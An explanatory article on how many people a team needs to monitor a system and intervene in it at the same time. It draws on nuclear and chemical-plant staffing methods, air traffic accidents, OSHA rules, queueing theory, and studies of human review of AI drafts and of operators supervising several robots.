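# Minimum staffing for teams that must both monitor and intervene

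## What a minimum staffing threshold is

A minimum staffing threshold is the smallest number of qualified, fit people on duty who can monitor a system and intervene in it at the same time, to a stated standard, in a stated scenario. Monitoring means gathering and reading information about the system to notice when it needs action. Intervening means acting on the system to stop, correct or contain something. The people who run nuclear reactors, chemical plants, control towers, ships and fire crews all need such a threshold. The infantry squad is the best-studied case. The threshold for human oversight of AI, where people monitor an AI system's actions or outputs and can stop, reverse or correct them, is still unsettled.

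The nuclear industry has the closest thing to an official definition. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), which licenses Canada's reactors, defines the "minimum staff complement" in *REGDOC-2.2.5, Minimum Staff Complement* as the fewest workers with specified qualifications that a facility must have available at all times. That number must be enough for every credible event, including the one that needs the most people. The CNSC also expects operators to determine how many people are needed to monitor the indicators and alarms and to work the controls promptly, then to show in exercises that the minimum crew can monitor, control and stabilise the plant.

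The standard and the scenario matter as much as the headcount. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, developed a staffing check for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. They pointed out that after an upset, a smaller team may have to shut down a plant that a larger team would have kept running. The standards of shutting the plant down safely and keeping it running can therefore give different thresholds for the same plant on the same night.

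Performance may decline gradually as a team shrinks, or there may be a minimum size below which the team cannot operate safely. Brabazon and Conlin thought it logical that every plant has a safe minimum, but accident reports gave them little evidence, because investigators rarely name staffing as a cause and may take staffing levels as given. Their strongest evidence came from research on nuclear plant simulators, in which a reduced team eventually reached a point where it could not keep control.

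### Why monitoring and intervening compete for the same people

An intervention draws attention away from the system when it most needs watching. Something has already gone wrong, conditions are changing quickly, and somebody has to check whether the remedy is working. The person applying the remedy is badly placed to do that. According to a 1997 paper by Desaulniers on stress among control room operators, cited by Brabazon and Conlin, people under stress concentrate on the cues central to their task and become less sensitive to others. Their work on the central task may even improve, so an operator can do a repair well while missing a nearby alarm.

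The collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington on 29 January 2025 shows how monitoring and intervening compete for one person's attention. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, presented its analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. One controller was working two positions at once, local control for aeroplanes and helicopter control. In the last two minutes before the collision, he and the aircraft on his frequencies exchanged 29 transmissions, and the number of aircraft he was handling rose to 12. He spoke with six of them and had to track the other six without speaking to them. Each radio exchange draws a controller's attention towards the aircraft at the other end, so every instruction he gave took attention away from monitoring the rest.

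The controller noticed the conflict. About 20 seconds before the collision, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. The crew of another airliner called him for the third time, and he was talking to them when the two aircraft hit. All 67 people aboard died. The NTSB listed the high workload of the combined positions as one of several causal factors, which also included heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

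The tower had an assistant controller whose main duties included watching the traffic and alerting her colleague to conflicts, but she was writing down helicopter movements when the alert sounded. Some controllers told investigators that combining positions gave a better picture of the traffic and saved the effort of coordinating with a colleague, advantages that are lost when people are added. The board still concluded that the traffic that night called for separate positions.

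In a chemical plant, monitoring and intervening often conflict because the person at the panel has to leave the room to fix something. Brabazon and Conlin's decision tree covers whether the control room operator goes out into the plant, and whether his longest absence exceeds the shortest time in which an unrecoverable situation can develop. It also covers what happens if a problem delays him or he falls, how he learns of an alarm while he is out, and whether there is a back-up. A site without good answers fails the check. By the same reasoning, one person can safely alternate between the two jobs only when every gap in monitoring is shorter than the time the system takes to get out of control.

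### A team with a threshold of three

Suppose a small plant runs overnight and one person watches the panel. If a pipe leaks, two others have to go out and isolate it. One person monitors and two intervene, so the threshold is three. This assumes, for now, that everyone on the team can do every job.

On-duty strength is the number of qualified, fit people present at a given moment. The margin is on-duty strength minus the threshold. It is the number of people the team can lose before either monitoring or intervention stops.

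| On-duty strength | Margin | What happens when the pipe leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | One person watches, two isolate the leak, and one is free to relieve the monitor or replace somebody who gets hurt |
| Three | 0 | One person watches and two isolate the leak, with nobody in reserve |
| Two | −1 | One person watches while the leak goes on, or both go out and nobody watches |

Three people are enough only if the list of jobs is complete. Somebody may also have to call the fire brigade and talk to site security, and Brabazon and Conlin want people other than the operators recovering the plant to do that. If the call has to happen while the team is dealing with the leak, and nobody outside the team can make it, the threshold is four.

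The two-person team is in single-function operation, meaning it can monitor or intervene but not both at once. If it only monitors, one person can follow the leak, warn others and call for help, while the other can prepare the intervention but not carry it out. The damage grows, but the team knows how fast. If it only intervenes, both people go out and may well stop the leak, but nobody sees pressure building elsewhere or learns that closing the valve has made something worse. A team in this second state is easy to mistake for a fully functioning one, because everyone is busy and the visible problem is shrinking.

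A two-person team may also be tempted to send one person out to attempt a two-person job while the other stays at the panel. The intervention then falls below the standard that set the threshold, even though both tasks appear to be covered. If the person sent out gets hurt, the team is down to one.

A real team cannot assume that everyone can do every job. If the monitor drops out, someone else has to move to the panel. Moving a person into an empty role is called substitution, and it brings delay and a loss of skill. A team of four in which nobody can read the panel is further from meeting the threshold than you would expect from its size.

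### Best team size, roster strength and ratio

People often treat the minimum staffing threshold, below which some function stops, as the same thing as the best team size, which gives the most performance for its cost. The two can differ widely. Brabazon and Conlin describe experiments at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland and the Halden laboratory in Norway that varied both crew size and the type of control room. Larger crews did better with conventional displays, where operators had to piece the data together themselves, but an extra person brought little benefit in a highly computerised control room. That result does not justify cutting crews. The computerised rooms raised workload, and raised it more for the smaller crews. The benefit of adding a person also doesn't show whether a function would stop with one person fewer.

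Roster strength is the number of people an organisation employs so that it can keep up its on-duty strength around the clock. It is always much larger than the threshold. Three posts filled day and night come to 504 hours a week, or more than twelve people at 40 hours each, before anyone takes leave or falls ill. *Implementation of CNSC Regulatory Guide G-323 at Pickering Nuclear Generating Station*, by Shoukas, Vieira and Phyland, separates the two by defining the minimum complement as the people who must be present on a given shift. This distinction is useful in the Washington tower case, where the facility as a whole was below its target staffing level, but a supervisor and four controllers were working that evening, and the NTSB judged that number adequate. The helicopter position had no controller of its own because the tower had merged the posts, although people were available to split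 them, so a larger roster would not by itself have changed that.

Staffing can also be expressed as a ratio of people to systems watched, such as one controller to ten aircraft. A ratio is useful because it describes how thinly someone's attention is spread. The Washington controller said he felt "a little overwhelmed" at around ten aircraft. But a ratio doesn't specify who acts, and unlike a threshold, it ties staffing directly to the number of systems. If the example plant had half as many pipes, a fixed ratio would halve the staff, but a leak would still need two people and the panel would still need one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction, as a problem of dividing one supervisor's limited attention across a fleet. Here too, even a well-chosen ratio of agents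 to supervisors would not determine who watches the rest of the fleet while the supervisor deals with one agent.

### How a team loses usable people

Attrition is any loss of usable members, whether through injury, illness, fatigue, resignation or reassignment. The simplest kind is a sudden loss, such as when someone collapses mid-job and a team of three becomes a team of two.

Fatigue lowers the number of people a team can rely on, even when every position is filled. The Washington supervisor had worked various positions for more than four hours, including at least the last two as supervisor. The NTSB thought it unlikely that he was short of sleep, but concluded that complacency and his long time on position had probably made him less alert. He did not recall the conflict alert going off. The board cited a 1989 simulator study by Thackray and Touchstone, in which people took longer to detect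 complex events, such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, after more than 90 minutes on task. Lack of sleep adds to this effect. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2021 that only 14% of US Navy officers were getting adequate sleep.

A person who cannot hold the post to the stated standard, whether because of fatigue or lack of training, counts as zero towards the threshold. Counting a tired monitor as half a person hides the problem, because two half-alert people at one panel may both miss the same alarm. The CNSC expects a fitness-for-duty programme to confirm that anybody filling a minimum-complement post is physically and mentally capable of doing it.

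Resignations affect shifts more slowly. They shrink the roster first, and the remaining staff get more tired as they take extra shifts to keep three people on duty.

Reassignment can take people away from a task while they are healthy, trained and sometimes still in the room. At New York's LaGuardia airport on 22 March 2026, two controllers were on duty, the normal number for that shift. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), one became occupied with an emergency on the ground, and the other took over both of their radio frequencies. He cleared a fire truck to cross a runway about two minutes after he had cleared an airliner to land on it. Eight seconds later, after giving a taxi instruction to another aircraft, he told the truck to stop. The collision killed both pilots. The tower's surface surveillance system had raised no alert, and investigators have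 not yet issued a probable cause. AVweb's *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers* relayed reports that two more controllers had left about an hour before their shifts ended, but stressed that the NTSB has not determined whether staffing or their absence played a role. Still, the sequence shows how an emergency can occupy one of two people and leave the other with both sets of radio calls.

Large organisations can fail to track how many of their assigned staff are able to do their jobs. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported GAO's finding that the US Navy needed 84,379 enlisted sailors to crew its fleet and had 70,705 aboard in November 2023. The number who could do their jobs was lower still, because some of those sailors were ill or on loan elsewhere. According to the GAO, others may have lacked the training for their positions, and the Navy did not track how many sailors it had assigned to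 a ship but could not use.

### From definition to number

To set a threshold, planners first identify the tasks that must run at the same time in the worst credible event. They then size the monitoring by estimating utilisation, the share of a person's time that required work takes up. Next, they remove people one at a time, on paper or in a trial, until monitoring or intervening stops. The threshold is one more than the number left at that point. Planners then add people to cover rest and losses, and set a trigger, the strength at which the team declares itself too weak and drops an agreed part of its work. Finally, they test the number by running drills with only that many people, as the CNSC expects nuclear operators to do regularly.

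## Deciding which tasks must run at the same time

A threshold depends on the busiest minutes of a bad event. To find those minutes, planners choose the worst credible scenarios, list the tasks each one requires, draw them on a timeline and count the people needed at the peak. Wright and King (2020), in *Safe staffing levels*, give several reasons why companies get their numbers wrong. Some copy the staffing of a similar site. Others judge from everyday experience, which may not include an emergency, or forget the jobs that people do alongside their main one.

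### Choosing the scenarios

The scenario that is worst for staffing may not be the one that would do the most damage. A sudden explosion may leave operators with little they can do, while a power failure that trips several units at once can keep everybody busy for an hour. Brabazon and Conlin want the chosen scenarios to include the worst cases for both consequences and operator workload. They suggest drawing on events that would trigger the off-site emergency plan, incidents that would escalate unless contained on site, and lesser incidents that the control room must deal with to keep the process safe. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004), a user guide to their method from the energy industry's professional body, adds events that are not accidents, such as extreme weather. These can keep a team so busy that it misses the start of something worse.

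Each scenario needs enough detail for people to picture it. Planners should write down who is controlling the process, who could help, where each of them starts, and whatever determines the time available, such as the leak point, release rate and wind direction. The Energy Institute suggests being as specific as 2 a.m. on a Saturday in winter, with the team at minimum strength and the shift manager at the far end of the site. In trials of the method, Brabazon and Conlin found that operators tended to drift from the specific scenario towards the general situation, where there is usually somebody nearby to help.

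If staffing differs at night or at weekends, planners may have to run the same scenario again for those hours. The Energy Institute warns that more than about ten scenarios for one plant can produce more data than assessors can handle. A short list is good enough only if, for each group of similar events, planners include the one that requires the most work within the same few minutes.

### Counting people on a timeline

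Suppose an incident involves four tasks. One person monitors the plant throughout. Diagnosis takes one person from the start until minute 10. Notification, meaning the calls to site security and the emergency services, takes one person from minute 5 to minute 10. The action that stops the incident takes two people from minute 5 to minute 25.

| Minutes | Monitoring | Diagnosis | Notification | Action | People needed |
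|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| 5–10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10–25 | 1 | – | – | 2 | 3 |

The four tasks require five people at their peak, which lasts only five minutes. They add up to 80 person-minutes of work over 25 minutes, or 3.2 people on average, so a planner who looked only at the total might think four people could manage comfortably.

Suppose the two people who will carry out the action first do the diagnosis and the notification, then start the action at minute 10.

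| Minutes | Monitoring | Diagnosis | Notification | Action | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| 5–10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 10–30 | 1 | – | – | 2 | 3 |

The peak falls to three people, but the 20-minute action starts and ends five minutes later. With four people, two can start the action on time at minute 5, and the person doing the diagnosis can make the calls afterwards, from minute 10 to minute 15. The emergency services then hear about the incident five minutes late. The threshold for this incident is therefore three, four or five people, depending on which delay, if any, the plant can accept.

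To judge whether the delay is acceptable, planners need to know the time until the situation becomes unrecoverable as well as the timeline. The Energy Institute defines a scenario as unrecoverable when no intervention can prevent the unwanted consequence, for instance because the work would take longer to finish than the consequence takes to arrive. The finishing time therefore matters as well as the starting time. If a tank would overflow at minute 28, a team of five would prevent it with three minutes to spare, but a team of three would finish two minutes too late.

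Process and safety engineers should calculate the time available, and operators should check that the task times are realistic. The managers accountable for the plant's safety must then decide in advance whether to accept the delay, and record their reasons. That decision shouldn't be left to whoever fills in the shift roster, or to a team of three that discovers at minute 5 that it needs two more people. The Energy Institute recommends a similar division for changes in general, with the assessment team making recommendations and management deciding.

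The three-person schedule also assumes that the same two people can diagnose the fault and do the physical work. If only the monitor knows how to diagnose the fault, the schedule fails even with three people. Wright and King advise listing the competences each sub-task needs and noting any task that a second person has to check independently.

Distance can also change which tasks overlap. The Energy Institute's guide counts the time to get into position, with tools, as part of a task's duration. If someone leaves the control room at minute 10 and walks for three minutes, the action starts at minute 13. Communication takes time as well because, according to the guide, people cannot perform other actions while they are communicating. The guide suggests moving markers around a site plan as the scenario unfolds to check that nobody has to be in two places at once.

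The timeline should include outside help from the moment it can do useful work. In the Energy Institute guide's example of a leak and fire, the fire service responds quickly but takes far longer to be ready to put the fire out. According to the guide, if the leak is likely to ignite within 54 minutes, the team will probably not recover the situation in time.

### The HSE method: principles, trees and ladders

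A timeline can leave out tasks that nobody remembered to include. Brabazon and Conlin's staffing check for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is a structured way to look for these missing tasks. The HSE had noticed chemical sites cutting their operating teams and worried that the remaining staff could not control an emergency. Its *Human factors* web page on staffing levels lists the method as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change.

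The first part, called the physical assessment, tests a staffing arrangement against six principles:

1. Skilled operators supervise the process continuously, which means they can gather information and intervene when required.
2. Phones, visitors, paperwork and nuisance alarms distract operators as little as possible, so that they don't miss a real alarm.
3. Operators can reach any extra information they need for diagnosis and recovery, and it is correct and intelligible.
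4. Communication between the control room and the field is reliable, with a back-up where necessary that the same fault cannot knock out.
5. Staff who have to help with diagnosis or recovery can get there in time.
6. Operators can concentrate on making the plant safe, while other people make the time-consuming calls.

The first principle links monitoring to intervening but doesn't require one person to do both. In *Assessing the Safety of Process Operation Staffing Arrangements*, a shorter account of the method, Conlin and Brabazon (2001) accept that a site may supervise the process satisfactorily from outside the main control room.

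Assessors take each scenario through eight decision trees of yes-or-no questions. The three trees on detection cover whether someone is always in the control room, whether the operator has to leave the console, and what else the operator does besides monitoring. The five on diagnosis and recovery cover the information and help the operator needs, who carries out the recovery actions, how people in the control room communicate with those in the field, and what else the operator has to do meanwhile.

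A staffing arrangement can still pass if the operator might be distracted. Assessors ask what would happen if the operator missed the first alarm. It might sound again at the next warning level or go to somebody else, or the process might shut itself down safely. If the response depends on a person, they also ask whether that person would still have time to act. In the last tree, they ask the same question about a new alarm that sounds while the operator is busy recovering from the first problem. Brabazon and Conlin warn against optimism here, because one failure in a thousand attempts at a complex task would be exceptional performance.

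Conlin and Brabazon describe a site with large quantities of toxic gas where one operator per shift ran a batch process. He monitored it from the control room, worked on the plant and loaded tankers a few minutes up the road. The control room had no emergency stop, and he had to operate the isolation valves out on the plant. The assessors tried two scenarios, both of which had happened at the site within the previous two years. In the first, gas leaked from a flange at night, and the site failed the two trees about absence from the control room and the console, as well as the one about who carries out the recovery. In the second, a contractor damaged a pipe during the day, and the site failed only the recovery tree.

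Their proposed remedies were mostly technical, including an emergency stop in the control room and an alarm that would contact site security if the operator failed to acknowledge two audible signals. A separate hazard study had already recommended both, so the trees confirmed a known weakness on these points. The authors traced the problems to having one operator for both the control room and the plant. Technology could shorten the dangerous gaps but would still leave one person doing both jobs.

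The second part of the method covers conditions that a timeline leaves out, such as fatigue, training, and whether operators would be willing to shut down the plant despite the cost. Assessors grade each one on a "ladder" that runs from poor practice to best practice, with a line marking the minimum acceptable level. They start at the bottom and stop at the first rung the site does not fully meet, even if it meets some of the higher ones. At a seminar on the draft method, some industry delegates asked for an overall score. Brabazon and Conlin had left one out because good results in one area could hide bad results in another.

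A site stays below the pass line on the teamworking ladder if it assumes that people on call will arrive in time, or if its support staff work in another area and can come only when that area can spare them. To pass, it needs support staff within the production area whose defined role includes helping. Planners can apply the same test to the timeline, where someone who might be free doesn't count towards the threshold.

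#### Why the method gives no minimum

Before using the trees, assessors have to specify who does what and where each person starts. The trees test only that arrangement. If it passes, a smaller team with a better division of work might pass too. If it fails, the site may be able to fix the problem by redistributing tasks, changing a procedure or upgrading its controls, and adding a person might not help if that person is given the wrong job. Brabazon and Conlin therefore say that the method can flag a team that is too small but cannot calculate the minimum or optimum size.

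A planner can use the assessment to search for the minimum staffing by removing one person, redividing the work as well as possible, and repeating the assessment until no workable division passes. The result may be too high if the planner overlooks a division that would have passed with fewer people.

The evidence for the method mostly concerns whether people can use it. HSE inspectors reviewed it, and the authors tried it on a sample of scenarios at working sites to see whether it was practical and its findings credible. They didn't test whether sites that passed went on to have fewer accidents. One delegate at the seminar called it very subjective and dependent on the auditor. Control room operators did most of the work on the trees, and even colleagues who had held the job a few years earlier felt too removed from it to answer the questions, so an assessment done without current operators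 is probably not worth much.

### Field and support roles

Wright and King criticise the HSE method for covering only how the control room identifies and responds to alarms. They say it isn't meant to cover maintenance staff, field operators who inspect leaking equipment, or on-site firefighters. They were presenting a guide that would go further than the HSE method, and King worked for the Energy Institute, which published the guide.

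The criticism is partly right. In their case studies, Brabazon and Conlin often had to assess the whole shift team, and they thought the method suited this. The Energy Institute reported in 2004 that companies had used it successfully for scenarios involving only field operators. But most of the questions start from the control room operator, and the Energy Institute notes that the recovery actions tree does not examine in any detail the many scenarios where control room and field staff work together, so a plant could work through all eight trees without counting how many people the field job takes.

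The 2004 guide filled part of this gap with its timelines and movement tracking. It also has assessors map who talks to whom, which can show a dependence on one person that a headcount would miss. In its example, one control room operator is the link to both the fire service and the gatehouse, every link relies on a single channel, and the operating team cannot contact the fire crew once the crew is on site.

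The guide adds a ladder for automated plant. Automatic controls can hide a small fault at first by compensating for it, leaving the operator less time to respond once it appears. The guide calls for proof that a machine will always handle a task before a planner leaves that task off the timeline. Without that proof, the assessors have to consider how an operator would notice a failure and take over.

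The Energy Institute's *Guidance on ensuring safe staffing levels* (2021) widened the scope to operations and maintenance staff. In the method Wright and King described while the guidance was in development, planners first list the activities and map each one. They then work out the staffing for each activity, using experienced judgement for simple tasks and a timeline or workload assessment for harder ones. Next they add supervision, shift patterns and auxiliary duties, combine the results into a list of required posts, and check the claims behind it.

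One worked example is a plant that was closing down and had fewer operators on each shift. If the normal water supply failed, the remaining staff had one hour to fetch and lay hoses, connect them, start generators and pumps, and open an emergency valve. The work involved control room operators and field engineers in different places, and some tasks had to be done at the same time. The assessors put the tasks on a timeline, assigned a post to each, and used this to define the minimum set of posts that the site had to keep. The task times came from a desktop walkthrough, so a drill with real hoses would be a sensible way to check that the tasks can be done within the hour.

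### Two emergency jobs for one person

A timeline can also be wrong if different plans rely on the same person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, looked into this in the 1990s. Its rules set minimum numbers for licensed operators but not for other staff. Separate rules required a fire brigade, emergency responders and prompt notification of the authorities. A plant could meet all these requirements on paper by counting the same person for more than one of them.

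The NRC's *Issue 175* reports that some plants had given fire-brigade and security duties to operations staff. Others had given a second job, such as leading the fire brigade or handling communications, to the shift technical advisor, whose main function in an accident is to assess what is happening and give the shift supervisor engineering advice. The NRC had itself encouraged plants in 1986 to combine the advisor's post with that of a senior reactor operator. At 20 of the 79 sites that had a dedicated advisor, the advisor was only on call, and NRC staff doubted that an on-call advisor could keep up with the state of the plant.

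In an industry survey, 110 of 113 licensees replied, and all 110 reported that their staffing was adequate after checking it against two real events. But the licensees were assessing themselves, and some had added staff, moved duties or modified equipment after the NRC's first warning. In the NRC's own survey, operators at some plants worried that they had too few people for certain complex events.

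Researchers then studied seven facilities by walking through accidents chosen to stretch the staff. They found that the licensees had no systematic process for setting staffing levels, although suitable methods existed. Typical crews were larger than the rules required, but the companies were cutting costs. Even at plants with reactors from similar vendors, staff made very different decisions in the same scenario, which created different work in the control room and elsewhere in the plant. A peak count from one plant may therefore be wrong for a similar plant.

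The NRC resolved the issue without new requirements. It sent the findings to licensees and said it would keep monitoring the issue and act plant by plant. Its staff believed there was not enough basis for a regulatory analysis that would justify industry-wide rules, which is not the same as finding that the crews were large enough. A planner can look for the same problem by assigning a named person to every task in every emergency plan and checking whether anyone has two tasks in the same minute.

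### Rules that keep roles apart

Sometimes the law decides which jobs one person may combine. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a "two-in, two-out" rule for firefighters inside burning buildings, in its respiratory protection standard, 29 CFR 1910.134. Where the air is immediately dangerous to life or health (IDLH), at least two firefighters must go in together and "remain in visual or voice contact with one another at all times". The standard also requires that "at least two employees are located outside the IDLH atmosphere". A normal entry therefore needs at least four people.

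The rule lets one of the two people outside also serve as incident commander or safety officer, but only if that person can still assist or rescue "without jeopardizing the safety or health of any firefighter working at the incident". By that test, a pump operator would not count as one of the two if leaving the pump cut off water to the crew inside. A note to the rule also allows firefighters to carry out an emergency rescue before the whole team has assembled.

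OSHA's standard for permit-required confined spaces, 29 CFR 1910.146, covers places such as tanks where the air could poison or suffocate a worker. An attendant outside keeps count of the people inside, stays in contact with them, orders them out if conditions become dangerous, and calls rescuers if needed. The attendant must perform "no duties that might interfere with the attendant's primary duty" of looking after the people inside. One attendant may monitor several spaces, but only if they can do the whole job properly for each.

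The attendant can intervene from outside, for example by hauling someone up on a line. An attendant trained and equipped for rescue may go in, but only after being "relieved by another attendant". One worker and one attendant are enough for a routine entry, but if the rescue plan relies on that attendant going in, the timeline must include a second attendant before the rescue starts.

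## Calculating how much one monitor can handle

Even if a timeline assigns the monitoring to one person, that person can still have too much to do. Whether one monitor is enough depends on how much work the system generates and how reliably the monitor notices it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to calculate fairly precisely how much work one monitor can handle. The evidence on noticing is messier, but most of it suggests that the calculated limits are too high.

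### When the monitor can keep up

Suppose a system raises alerts, and the monitor takes a few minutes to read, check and close each one. The monitor can keep up only if the work arriving each hour is less than the attention available:

*alerts per hour × minutes per alert < minutes of attention available per hour*

Sixteen alerts an hour, at four minutes each, take 64 minutes to handle. The monitor can close only 15 an hour, so eight are waiting by the end of an eight-hour shift. Even 15 an hour is too many unless they arrive at perfectly regular intervals. A monitor who is idle for ten minutes cannot use that time on alerts that haven't arrived yet, so the queue still grows in the long run.

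Twelve alerts an hour at four minutes each add up to 48 minutes of work. The monitor's utilisation is 80%, which seems to leave a comfortable 12 minutes spare. Alerts still have to wait, though, because some arrive close together. If they arrive at random, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the average wait:

*average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × (1 + variability) ÷ 2 × handling time*

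Variability here means the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its average. If every alert takes exactly four minutes, variability is zero and the average wait is eight minutes. If handling times still average four minutes but have a standard deviation of four minutes, the average wait doubles to 16 minutes, although the monitor is no busier.

Small distractions can make alerts wait much longer. If phone calls and paperwork take ten minutes of every hour, the same 48 minutes of alerts have to fit into 50 minutes. Utilisation rises to 96%, and the long-run average wait goes from eight minutes to almost an hour. This supports Brabazon and Conlin's principle of keeping phones and paperwork away from operators.

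### What one intervention does to the queue

Suppose the monitor who gets 12 alerts an hour spends 30 minutes intervening. Six alerts arrive in that time and nobody looks at them. Once back, the monitor can close 15 alerts an hour while 12 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only three an hour and takes two hours to clear.

The delay affects many more than six alerts. If an alert arrives exactly every five minutes, starting when the monitor leaves, the first waits 30 minutes, the next waits 29, and so on. Thirty alerts wait, and 24 of them arrive after the monitor has returned. If the standard is to look at every alert within ten minutes, 20 of them miss it.

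The average load hides this problem. One such intervention raises utilisation over an eight-hour shift from 80% to about 86%, which still looks manageable. In general, the time to clear the backlog is the length of the intervention multiplied by utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation), so it rises steeply as the monitor gets busier:

| Alerts per hour | Utilisation | Average wait without an intervention | Time to clear the backlog after a 30-minute intervention |
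|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10.5 | 70% | 5 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes | 2 hours |
| 13.5 | 90% | 18 minutes | 4 hours 30 minutes |

These figures assume that every alert takes four minutes and that no other intervention interrupts the recovery. Spare capacity helps the monitor catch up, but even at 50% utilisation, the system still goes unwatched for half an hour. Ranking alerts by urgency can protect the serious ones, but only if the system ranks them correctly before anyone has looked at them.

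Two people who share the alerts equally are each 40% busy. When one leaves to intervene, the other takes all the alerts and is 80% busy, so the backlog of six never builds up. The threshold for an intervention that needs one person is therefore two people, provided either can monitor the whole system alone and an average wait of eight minutes is acceptable.

### When AI help relieves an overloaded team

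A team that cannot keep up may try to shorten the handling time with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team in which an AI system drafts the answer to a task and a person reviews it. Some errors get past the reviewer and come back later as extra work, or rework. The human time for an AI-assisted task is then:

*review time + chance that an error escapes × time to put it right*

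AI reduces the load only if checking and repairing its draft takes less time than doing the task by hand, no matter how quickly it produces the draft.

Suppose the alerts in the example rise to 18 an hour. At four minutes each, they require 72 minutes of work an hour, too much for one monitor. Suppose also that an AI system suggests a response to each alert, and the monitor takes two minutes to check it. An error the monitor misses takes ten minutes to fix.

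| Share of alerts with an escaped error | Human time per alert | Work per hour if AI assists with every alert | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 minutes | 54 minutes | The monitor can keep up |
| 15% | 3.5 minutes | 63 minutes | The load is lighter, but the queue still grows |
| 20% | 4 minutes | 72 minutes | AI saves nothing |

Even if only 10% of alerts have an escaped error, more than two-thirds of alerts must go through the AI system for the queue to become stable. The monitor has 12 minutes too much work each hour, and sending every alert through AI would save 18 minutes.

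Tasks can wait a long time even in a stable queue. Most AI-assisted tasks need only a quick review, but a few need long repairs, and this variability lengthens the wait for other tasks. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main numerical example, a task done by hand takes one hour on average and varies little. With AI, every task needs half an hour of review and 15% come back for repairs, which brings the average to 0.85 hours.

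In this example, AI saves 15% of the work but lengthens the average wait unless the manual team is already more than about 76% busy. When one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. When nine tasks arrive every ten hours, AI cuts the average wait from about five hours to about three.

Rework is a particular problem for a monitoring team because an alert closed by mistake may turn into an incident. Correcting the mistake then requires an intervention, and if the monitor has to do it, all the other alerts must wait.

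Bartolucci and Vivo also modelled a reviewer who weighs the harm from errors against the harm from delay. Checking one draft holds up the rest of the queue, so as the queue grows, the reviewer checks only drafts that seem more likely to contain an error. In one example, when riskier drafts become more common, the cut-off for checking rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong would then go through unchecked. A manager who looks only at waiting times could mistake this for a team that is coping well.

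The model treats all reviewers as one pool of attention and all tasks as alike, and the authors didn't test it on a real workplace. Its conditions are still a useful checklist of what to measure. Errors that escape review are the hardest to measure because they may appear months later or affect another team, and leaving them out makes the AI system look more helpful than it is.

### Counting machines instead of alerts

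Researchers who study people supervising several robots or drones usually measure load by the number of machines. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used the term "fan-out" for their estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to correct it.

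*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

With a neglect time of 10 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, fan-out is six, because the operator can spend 2 minutes on each of five other robots while the first runs unattended.

Six robots at 2 minutes each fill the whole 12-minute cycle, so the operator's utilisation is 100%. This works only if the robots need help one after another, with no overlaps, and if the operator always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time a machine spends waiting for attention:

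*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

One minute of waiting reduces the number of robots one operator can handle from six to 4.3, or four whole robots. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one (a queue) or hasn't realised that it needs help (a loss of situation awareness).

Both formulas treat neglect time as a property of the machine, but it also depends on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich noted that people who don't trust a robot step in sooner. They also expected each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more to remember. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguished how long a robot can manage alone from how long a person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots a person could handle.

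Averages are a further problem for minimum staffing, because an average interaction time of 2 minutes may include an occasional 30-minute intervention. With a neglect time of 10 minutes, all the other robots would need attention before the operator had finished. A planner should therefore use fan-out for routine work and put long interventions on the timeline as separate tasks.

### Experiments with busy operators

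Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulator. Twelve people, nine of whom had flown aircraft, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. They were split into four groups of three with different levels of computer support, ranging from a table of times to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

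Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't realised they needed help. Waits of the second kind made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the computer support. The cut was 36% even for the most automated version, where operators mainly had to veto mistakes.

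One group had software meant to reduce workload by warning of upcoming busy periods and suggesting changes to the schedule. Its members became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones.

Cummings and Mitchell warned that the small sample limits how far the results generalise. They also had to infer what operators had noticed. If a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, they counted the delay as a loss of awareness, although the operator might have been thinking. Every operator supervised four drones, so the experiment didn't directly test how many drones would be too many for one operator.

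Planners often use 70% utilisation as a ceiling, which leaves room for bursts and for work they forgot to include. Cummings and Mitchell cited earlier studies in which performance got significantly worse above that level, but didn't test it themselves. A monitor doesn't suddenly fail at 70%, since the queueing formula has no break there. At four minutes per alert, the ceiling allows ten alerts an hour, so the monitor with 12 already has too many.

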